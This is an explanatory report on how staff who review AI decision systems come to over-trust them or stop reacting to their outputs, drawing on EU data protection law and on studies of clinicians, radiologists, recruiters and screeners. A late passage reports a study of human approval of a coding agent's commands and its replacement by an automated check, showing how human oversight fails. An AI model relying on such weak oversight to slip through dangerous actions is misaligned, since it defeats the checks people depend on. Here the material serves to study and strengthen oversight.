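# Over-entrustment and desensitisation among staff who work daily with AI decision systems

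## What are over-entrustment and desensitisation, and why do they matter for human intervention?

Public offices, banks, employers, police forces and hospitals use software to score, rank or flag the people they deal with. In many of these organisations, a member of staff reviews the output before the organisation acts on it. Over-entrustment and desensitisation can both make that review less effective. Over-entrustment means leaving more of a judgment to a system than its reliability justifies. Desensitisation is the weakening of a person's response to outputs, warnings or consequences through repeated exposure. Both matter in European data protection law, which has stricter rules for decisions made by a machine alone than for decisions that a person has genuinely examined.

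In an invented example, a benefits officer reviews 100 fraud flags a day, raised by software that compares what claimants declare with tax and bank records. Approving a flag stops the claimant's payments and sends a letter demanding money back, while rejecting it closes the matter. A seven-and-a-half-hour day allows four and a half minutes per flag, and in the first weeks the officer uses that time to open the file, read the payslips and sometimes ring an employer. About ten flags a day turn out to be wrong, and the officer rejects most of those. Six months later the software's accuracy has not changed, but the officer approves 98 flags a day, most of them within seconds. At least eight people a day now lose their payments by mistake. The officer also signs off a daily list of claims that the software has not flagged, and hardly reads that either.

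### The system, the reviewer and the controller

Automated decision-making (ADM) means reaching a decision about a person by technical means, with or without AI. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also counts systems that run on fixed rules. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. A decision-support system gives a score, flag or recommendation, but a person formally decides. The benefits software is, at least nominally, a decision-support system.

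Labelling a system "decision support" can be misleading. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under a system's influence, though it does not classify every decision-support system as automated decision-making (ADM). Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises the organisation to treat the system as if it ran on its own and to organise oversight accordingly.

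The reviewer is the member of staff who checks, accepts or changes the system's output. Other writers use the terms operator, assessor or overseer. The EDPS defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system, but in practice a reviewer may have neither. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. For the benefits officer, it fell from nearly ten per cent to two. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for that processing. Here the controller is the benefits authority, whatever the officer does or fails to do.

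### A belief about the system and a weakened response

The officer may have come to believe that 99 flags in 100 are right when only 90 are, which is over-entrustment. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes how trust can grow from delegating a well-understood task to handing over part of the judgment itself. Matching two sets of records is a well-understood task, but the officer has also stopped judging whether a mismatch amounts to fraud or comes from a late payslip.

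Desensitisation can occur without any mistaken belief about the system. The officer may know that ten flags in a hundred are wrong, and say so to colleagues, but still click through. The word "fraud" on the screen used to prompt the officer to look at the file. After some 12,000 flags it rarely does, and the letter that goes out afterwards no longer troubles anyone in the office.

Over-entrustment does not require repetition. A new colleague can over-trust the software on the first morning if a manager describes it as nearly infallible. If the office placed a seeded error, meaning a known wrong output, among the real cases given to this newcomer and to a desensitised officer, both would probably miss it. But if both were asked how often the software is wrong, only the newcomer would give a badly wrong answer.

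There is less evidence for desensitisation in the strict sense than talk of "alert fatigue" suggests. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared it with another explanation, cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software issued reminders about matters such as vaccines and screening. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10 per cent with each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But when the researchers followed six newly introduced reminders month by month, they did not find the decline after an initial peak that desensitisation would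 predict. Six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study they cite did find such a decline: responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial dropped from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks. A low response rate therefore does not by itself show that repeated exposure has reduced responses.

Loss of attention can lead to either a very high or a very low override rate, which complicates applying this research to the benefits office. Clinicians who stop paying attention to alerts dismiss them, and Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49 to 96 per cent. An inattentive benefits officer instead approves the flags, because approval is the quick way to clear the queue.

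### Automation bias, automation complacency and their opposite

Psychologists named related problems long before the current generation of AI, mostly in work on aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people use the cue as a mental shortcut instead of carefully seeking and weighing information themselves. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants.

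Researchers usually studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in each. They found both in novices and experts, and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

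The older terms, bias and complacency, are therefore not synonyms for the newer ones, over-entrustment and desensitisation. Over-entrustment can produce both bias and complacency, and desensitisation leads fairly directly to complacency. But complacency means only that someone checks too little, whatever the reason. An officer with a ringing phone and a waiting room to deal with may check too little while holding an accurate view of the software and still reacting to every flag.

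People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting an algorithm's advice even where it is more accurate than the alternative. Barot describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose human forecasts instead, although the human forecasters made up to twice as many errors. An officer who rejected flags on principle would let real fraud through and would examine cases no more closely than one who approved every flag.

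### Following a wrong output and missing what the system missed

Too much reliance leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong output, as when the officer approves a flag against a claimant whose income the software has confused with that of someone with the same name. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, the officer signs off an unflagged claim in which an obvious typing mistake has halved a family's payment.

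*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds in 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list contained one medicine clearly unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios and correctly warned of the unsafe medicine in another third. In the rest, it missed the unsafe medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The students' error rates, as a share of scenarios, were as follows.

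| | Missed the unsafe medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them against a drug reference built into the system, but this warning was not enough. Each student worked through only nine scenarios, so months of routine cannot explain their over-reliance. However, students in a simulation may take less care than a doctor treating a real patient.

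The same figures show why reliance as such is no fault. Unaided, the students missed the unsafe medicine about half the time; with correct alerts they missed it in one scenario in twelve. Anyone who performs like that alone has good reason to heed the software. Some rough arithmetic gives the limit. Count a missed danger and a refused safe medicine as equally bad, and assume that the students' habits stay as they were. They would then make fewer errors with the alerts than without them so long as the software was right in more than about two thirds of scenarios. (Patients might not accept that the two errors are equally bad, and the threshold moves with the weights.)

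How far a reviewer may rely on a system depends on what the reviewer could find out by checking, as well as on the system's average accuracy. The benefits software is right nine times in ten, but when it wrongly flags a claimant, the payslip that would clear them is in the file, and a reviewer could find it in four and a half minutes. Reliance is justified where a check would add little, or where the software does better than the person can. A reviewer who approves flags without reading the file, when the file would expose most of the mistakes, is over-relying on the software even though it is right 90 per cent of the time.

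### Why the law wants a person there, and what that person should achieve

The legal idea goes back to a French statute of 1978. The EU adopted it in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which preceded Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) finds the reasons for Article 15 in the European Commission's comments on the drafts. One was that people lose the chance to influence decisions about themselves if institutions judge them on their "data shadow" alone. Bygrave also sees in the comments a concern for human dignity. The Commission also feared that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".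 Because this fear is about how people use automated results, having an officer make the decision addresses it only if the officer examines the result.

Human intervention means that someone with the power to change or set aside an AI system's output examines it. This may happen before a decision takes effect, as in the benefits office, or afterwards, when the person concerned asks for it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that twelve of nineteen policies on solely automated decisions included an explicit right to human intervention.

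Oversight is a related but looser idea. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human who must take part in each decision, which is the natural reading of Article 22, from an overseer who monitors a running system and can step in without being involved in every case. The EU's AI Act requires this second kind of role for high-risk systems. It also mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of that choice in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

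In data protection law, human intervention is "meaningful" if it can affect the outcome and is more than a token gesture. Spain's data protection authority, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, asks for active participation with "a certain degree of relevance and capacity". Whether the officer's approvals, each made in seconds, would count as meaningful depends on the legal test under Article 22.

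The EDPS, which expressly offers no legal interpretation, uses "meaningful" a little differently and distinguishes it from "effective". Oversight is meaningful when a person is actively involved, improves the quality of the system's decisions, and has the power and position to monitor it in substance. It is effective when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The definitions overlap, since both include better decisions, but the first emphasises the reviewer's role and the second emphasises the result for the people affected. An officer with full authority to reject flags might read every file carefully and still let wrong ones through because the tax data in the file are out of date, leaving the claimants no better off.

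Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the terms as synonyms and ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions: the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions and attention, and intentions that fit the role. The benefits officer always has the first, since the reject button works as well in the sixth month as on the first day, but loses knowledge of the individual case by not opening the file.

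## Why does daily work with a mostly correct system reduce checking?

The benefits officer opened nearly every file in the first weeks but hardly any six months later, although the software was as accurate as before. Psychologists have several explanations for this change, mostly from research on cockpits, control rooms and X-ray screening rather than offices. The officer may have learned to trust the software, or may have moved attention to other work. Errors may be too rare to keep the officer looking for them. The officer may have stopped noticing the flag, which looks the same every time. After months of hardly reading any files, the officer may also have lost the knowledge needed to check them well. All of this can happen to one person at once, and the evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others.

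### Learned trust and the errors that nobody counts

Trusting a system that is usually right is sensible as long as the reviewer knows how often it is right. Daily work is a poor way to find out, because reviewers remember the errors they miss as correct outputs. Suppose a system makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, a rate of 3 per cent. A reviewer who catches 10 of them experiences an error rate of only 1 per cent, because the other 20 looked correct when the reviewer approved them. In general, if a system errs at rate *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the reviewer experiences an error rate of *c* × *e*, which is lower than the true rate unless the reviewer catches every error.

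The mistaken figure then affects how much the reviewer checks. Suppose that a reviewer reads all 1,000 files in the first month, finds all 30 errors, and decides that reading a third of the files is enough. In the second month the reviewer finds about 10 errors, counts them against all 1,000 files, and takes the error rate to be 1 per cent. This is a third of the earlier figure, so the reviewer cuts the reading to a third again, or one file in nine. With the same cut each month, the reviewer finds three or four errors in the third month and one in the fourth. The system still makes 30 errors a month, so 29 go through in the fourth month. No real reviewer follows so regular a rule, but it is common to count unread files as correct and to read less when errors seem rarer.

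The decline would stop if the reviewer divided the errors found by the number of files actually read, since 10 errors in 333 files is still 3 per cent. However, this works only if the reviewer spots every error in those files. If the reading is careless, or the file itself is out of date, the reviewer again counts missed errors as correct outputs and needs outside information to discover them, such as a successful appeal, an angry phone call or an audit of approved cases. If the reviewer learned of 10 of the 20 missed errors in this way, the apparent error rate would rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

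Staff hear about only some of the errors they miss. An appeal may go to another department months later, and a claimant who gives up without appealing leaves no record of the error. When the software fails to flag a real fraud, the person who benefits has no reason to report it. Missing feedback can also raise a reviewer's estimate of the error rate, because reviewers may not learn that they wrongly overruled a correct output. A reviewer who catches 10 errors in 1,000 cases and wrongly overrules 20 correct outputs will remember 30 disagreements and believe the error rate is 3 per cent. That estimate happens to be right if the reviewer also missed 20 errors.

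### Attention moves to other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that relying on automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In a flight simulation, 40 people steered by hand and managed fuel during four half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, while for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with the changing one.

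The contrast here is between steady and changing reliability, not between good and bad automation. When an automated routine's reliability stayed the same throughout, people had no reason to reconsider how closely to watch it. The benefits officer is in a similar position, with software that has been right nine times in ten for six months, without a noticeably bad week.

Trust cannot be the whole explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. The participants who missed failures were also steering and managing fuel. Neglecting those tasks had immediate consequences, whereas the automated task mostly needed no attention, so shifting attention to the steering was sensible until the routine failed.

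Competing demands are harder to identify in ordinary work. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when a single visit brought more of them, but Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance and a clinician's yearly number of patients or visits. This suggests that several demands arriving together are more harmful than a long list of cases taken one after another. But yearly totals are a crude measure of workload, and the researchers had no data on interruptions or on time pressure, which employers can also create through targets.

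A heavy workload can also make people rely less on a computer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, quotes a 1972 article by Sinaiko about people who shared the assignment of tasks with a computer. They left most of the assignment to the computer when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. Bainbridge took this as a sign that people's reliance on the computer depends on their view of its abilities as well as on the load. A busy reviewer who doubts the software may take work back from it.

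### Rare errors are easier to miss

Bainbridge also relied on Mackworth's 1950 "vigilance" studies, which she read as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep noticing what matters for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which very little happens. That limit applies most directly to someone who oversees a running system and waits for it to go wrong. The benefits officer makes a decision every few minutes, so there is no long uneventful period of watching. But wrong flags are still a small minority of what the officer sees, and a separate line of research covers the effect of that rarity.

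In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a target far more often when it seldom appears. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

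The players' attention depended on how often each particular item appeared, so an overall error rate is misleading. In the benefits office, one flag in ten is wrong. But if most wrong flags come from late payslips, the officer will learn to look for those. The software may confuse a claimant with someone of the same name only once in a thousand files, and the officer may miss that error even when checking carefully.

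Psychologists disagree about why rarity has this effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) sets out the established view: people who seldom find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner, so they make fewer correct detections as well as fewer false alarms. A newer explanation is that their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in a tenth of the displays for one group and in half for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else.

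When targets were rare, people missed more of them and reported more mind wandering on the displays that contained one. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target rarity added little to the prediction of who would miss targets. They did not conclude that rarity has no effect of its own, because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well and two decades of earlier work point to a direct effect. The frequent questions may also have made people more alert, in which case minds wander more in ordinary work than in the experiment.

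Their timing data suggest that speed is an unreliable way to judge reviewers. Rare targets made people quicker to answer correctly that nothing was there, while mind wandering made them slightly slower. A reviewer who spends three minutes on a file may therefore be reading it or may be distracted.

Becker and colleagues tested whether people find more targets when targets seem more common. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T, without being told whether their answers were right. They did this once with only those displays and once with 50 additional displays that came with feedback. Either all or half of the additional displays contained a T. The students found more of the targets in the displays without feedback when the additional ones were present, and false alarms stayed below about 2 per cent. A later experiment indicated that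 the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

Reviewers who see an error rate of 1 per cent instead of 3 underestimate the risk of error and open fewer files. If the result of the laboratory search experiments carries over, they also become worse at recognising errors in the files they do open. Slowing them down may not help much. Becker and colleagues include a forced delay before answering among the earlier remedies that proved disappointing, along with live feedback on which parts of the display the searcher had not yet looked at.

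It is uncertain how far the result carries over. A wrong fraud flag has no characteristic shape, and even with simple letters the benefit depended on a close match. In a version with two targets, extra displays containing one letter did little to help people detect the other. Neither of these 2026 experiments involved AI. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, proposes to test the hypothesis that rarity partly explains why AI tools for reading medical images help less in practice than theory predicts.

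### A warning that looks the same every time

Psychologists usually study desensitisation as habituation, and much of the relevant work concerns the security warnings computers display before a risky download. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow, while people looked at such warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply after the second exposure and kept falling. Behaviour can change as fast. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

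A single session in a scanner reveals little about a working week, so the same research group extended the experiment to five days. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that attention still declined. It recovered somewhat from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the week, according to the researchers' account in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, then ran a field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps, and people heeded the warnings substantially less over three weeks. In each of these studies, a warning that changed its appearance held people's attention better than one that stayed the same.

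These findings seem to conflict with the clinical records, in which Ancker and colleagues found no such decline for new reminders. Both could be right. If most of the drop in attention comes within the first few exposures, monthly averages would be low from the start and show no later decline. The studies also measure different things, since brain scans record how strongly a person processes a warning and acceptance rates record what the person does. A doctor can recognise a vaccine reminder at a glance and still order the vaccine.

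Clinicians tended to repeat their first response to an alert. If they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later instances for the same patient in the same year 88 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent if they had accepted it. For warnings about drug interactions and allergies, the figures were 99.9 and 58 per cent. This pattern may reflect habit, or it may reflect good judgement, since a patient who tolerated a combination of drugs in March will probably tolerate it in June. The study did not independently assess which overrides were correct.

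In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, since they had never relied on them. The term "alert fatigue" therefore covers a good deal of irritation with badly timed or irrelevant messages, which a reviewer can ignore while still paying attention to the rest.

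A benefits officer who no longer reacts to the word "fraud" can still check a case well, for example by spending two seconds on the flag and four minutes on the payslips. Habituation causes harm when the warning was the officer's only prompt to open the file.

### Losing the knowledge needed to take over

Even if something alerts the officer to a problem, after six months of approving flags the officer may no longer be able to deal with it well. Bainbridge described this loss of skill among operators of chemical plants and similar processes, who monitor automatic controls and take over in an emergency. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. This skill deteriorates without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Emergencies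 also call for more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

Knowledge fades in a similar way when people don't use it often. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom instruction cannot fully replace this. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire them. In the benefits office, an officer who used to ring employers knows which firms send their payroll data late. A colleague who joins after the software arrives cannot learn this from a screen of flags.

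Operators also need a current picture of the process, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists more of predictions and half-made decisions than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants manually came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act suddenly, without that preparation, has minimal information to act on.

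This is less of a problem in casework, because the file is still there tomorrow and an officer who opens it can rebuild the picture in a few minutes, if the employer allows the time. But the officer cannot so quickly regain a sense of what an ordinary file looks like, and without it an unusual one does not stand out. Requiring some visible activity from the reviewer will not restore that sense. Plants used to make operators log instrument readings to keep them attentive, and Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same objection applies to making officers tick a box to confirm that they have read the file.

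### Is monitoring a better system an impossible task?

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that a person who monitors an automatic system has an "impossible task". A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it is working properly. If the designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in a general way whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide what is acceptable. This argument does not depend on tiredness, habit or lost skill, so it would apply even to a fully attentive reviewer on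 the first day.

The argument is strong where its premises hold, but one premise is that the system does the job better, and in the benefits office this is true only on average. Suppose that the officer, working without the software, would get 80 cases in 100 right and the software gets 90. The officer can still improve the result by reading the payslips, which the software never saw. This might lead the officer to clear seven of the ten people the software wrongly flagged, and to wrongly clear one of the other ninety. Errors would fall from ten to four. The officer only has to recognise a decisive fact when the file contains one, and does not have to be the better judge overall.

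Another premise is that checking means doing the system's work again. This fits a credit model that weighs 200 variables, if the reviewer sees the same 200 variables and nothing else. A reviewer who disagrees with such a score is setting a weaker prediction against a stronger one, and the "impossible task" describes the position fairly well. But if the applicant phones to explain that one of the recorded debts belongs to a brother, the reviewer can correct the input without being able to follow the calculation. People are thus better placed to catch wrong or missing facts than a wrong weighing of the right ones. (They could catch some of the latter too if, as Bainbridge suggested, designers made the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even at some cost in efficiency.)

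The premise about real time applies least well to casework. A reactor fault may leave only seconds to respond, but a decision to stop someone's benefits can usually wait a few hours. Bainbridge ended the paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

The clinical data offer some support for the role of outside knowledge. Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are appropriate because clinicians know things about the patient that are missing from the structured record. They also found that nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings about four times as often as physicians, though both groups accepted fewer than one in a hundred. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may defer to the software more because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, the people with less independent knowledge followed the system more,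 as one would expect if such knowledge gives reviewers grounds to disagree.

The additional information helps only reviewers who use it. An officer who decides from the flag and the score alone knows less than the software, as in the position Bainbridge described, even though the decisive payslip is one click away. *The ironies of human factors (2025)*, which returns to her paper four decades later, defines an irony as a solution that enlarges the problem instead of solving it. A reviewer who works this way would fit that definition, because colleagues and claimants may rely on a check that nobody is carrying out.

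### When is it reasonable to check less?

Some decline in checking is healthy. As the Fox School of Business (2017) puts it in a summary of the warning experiments, habituation "isn't necessarily bad", since the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything. The officer who spends four and a half minutes on a flag cannot spend them on a claimant in the waiting room. A check is worth making when

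*e* × *d* × *H* > *t*,

where *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal it, *H* the harm that a correction would prevent, and *t* the value of the reviewer's time in its next best use.

Reading 100 files from the benefits software takes seven and a half hours. If the payslips reveal seven of the ten errors, the reading saves seven people from a wrongful demand, at about 64 minutes of work per person. With a system that is wrong only 3 times in 100, the same reading would find about two errors, at roughly three and a half hours each. Even that much time seems modest when the output stops a family's income, but it would be unreasonable for a reminder about a routine leaflet.

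People do not seem to make this calculation instinctively. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. An officer who knows that one flag in ten is wrong, and therefore opens one file in ten at random, will find only about a tenth of the wrong flags. If a check is worth the time on one file, it is worth the time on every file with the same *e*, *d* and *H*. The sensible way to save effort is to skip files that differ, such as those where a mix-up is unlikely because the software has matched a national insurance number as well as a name. But a rule based on known errors directs attention away from kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

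Reduced checking becomes a fault when reviewers rely on wrong numbers or weigh the effects on themselves instead of those on the claimant. A reviewer who estimates *e* from personal experience will set it too low, for the reason that the 1,000 cases illustrate. The reviewer also directly feels the time that checking takes, while the harm falls on a claimant they may never meet, so they tend to favour quick approval. Both problems can arise even when reviewers act in good faith. An officer who has approved flags for six months without hearing of a mistake has some reason to think that all is well, and the benefits authority usually holds the appeal records that would correct this belief.

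It also matters whether others know that officers are checking less. If the authority uses audited error rates to decide that officers will read only files above a certain risk, other people can examine that decision and change it when the software or caseload changes. If each officer gradually cuts back to the same level of reading without telling anyone, and still signs every case as reviewed, the authority will keep counting 100 checks a day when fewer are taking place.

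## What do studies of professionals working with AI show?

Much of the research behind these explanations used students, simulated cockpits or letters on a screen. Researchers have also studied doctors, recruiters, bank staff and software testers doing tasks close to their usual work, with real AI or with advice they believed came from AI. The results bear on both over-reliance and growing reliance, which are easy to confuse. Over-reliance means professionals accept wrong outputs they could have caught, and it may be present from the first day. Growing reliance means they accept more wrong outputs the longer they work with a system. The benefits officer whose approvals rose from about 90 flags a day to 98 is an example of growing reliance.

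There is less evidence on whether reliance on AI grows over time than on whether people over-rely on it at all. Researchers can test for over-reliance in an afternoon by giving people wrong advice and recording what they do, but testing for growing reliance requires repeated measurements over weeks or months, and far fewer researchers have attempted it.

### Wrong suggestions in medicine and programming

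The best-known figures come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

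Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The higher figures come from cases with a correct suggestion, so part of the drop may reflect how much good advice helped. Radiologists reading alone might have scored well below 80 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI, not how a real product performs.

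In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases with no recommendation and twelve with one, and a third of the recommendations were poor choices. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a bad one (0). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 with no recommendation and 0.299 with a poor one, a fall of about a sixth.

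That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than in the mammography study. One possible reason is that Jacobs and colleagues presented every recommendation as the product of a different model, so nobody could judge how reliable any one system was. The radiologists in the mammography study had just watched one system get ten cases right in a row. If that accounts for some of the difference, a reviewer can learn to trust a system within ten cases. But the tasks and professions also differ, and no one has compared the two designs on the same people.

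Neither experiment used the kind of AI that offices and hospitals are now buying, and Jacobs and colleagues collected their answers in August 2019. A more recent study looked at the treatment of actual patients. In adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer, software outlines the area to irradiate on the day's scan and a physician corrects the outline. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, published in April 2026, found that the accuracy of the corrected outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the software's original outlines, which they attribute to automation bias. Some of this dependence may instead arise because a bladder that is hard for software to outline may be hard for a physician too.

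Language models might make over-reliance worse, because their fluent, confident wording can suggest more certainty than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no direct test of it in the clinical studies it covers. The largest recent test of people reviewing a language model's actions comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before each action.

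Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment where a mistake would destroy nothing of their own, which may have made them careless. Even if developers working on their own code refused three times as often, they would still approve about 59 per cent of such commands.

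Anthropic ran the study to support a product change that replaced manual approval with an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it let through, so adding human approval behind the check would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic had an interest in a low human score, and one clearly dangerous command per session is a narrow test of a reviewer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that asking professionals to click "approve" ensures that they read what is on the screen.

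### Professionals also ignore good advice

Jacobs and colleagues found almost no benefit from correct advice. Clinicians scored 0.384 with a good recommendation, which was not significantly better than their unaided 0.357. They averaged 0.356 over all the cases with advice, good and bad. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself, so clinicians who accepted every recommendation would have nearly doubled their score, though they had no way of knowing this. Within the same session, bad advice harmed the clinicians' performance, yet they also showed algorithm aversion by making little use of good advice.

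They also found evidence against the assumption that contact with AI breeds trust in it. Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who called themselves "extremely familiar". Familiarity seems to have made clinicians more sceptical, but the more familiar clinicians were also less accurate and more confident, and they rated the recommendations as more helpful although they used them less.

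These associations are weak. The correlation between familiarity and accuracy was −0.188, so familiarity accounts for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. One in five participants also claimed extreme familiarity in 2019, and some may have exaggerated. Knowing about machine learning in general also differs from having used one system every day for a year. A psychiatrist who had read widely about the weaknesses of such models could still stop checking a particular one after months in which it was usually right.

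The largest study of decisions about jobs and loans had similar results. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. They then trained software to predict how well each person would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out. The professionals chose between two of these applicants twelve times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and earned more if the person they chose performed well.

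*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a peer-reviewed account of the experiment by the same team, reports that participants picked a given applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the AI rated that applicant two grades higher. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. With this low rate of agreement, they earned no more than people who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

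However, the AI did change who got chosen. Without it, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

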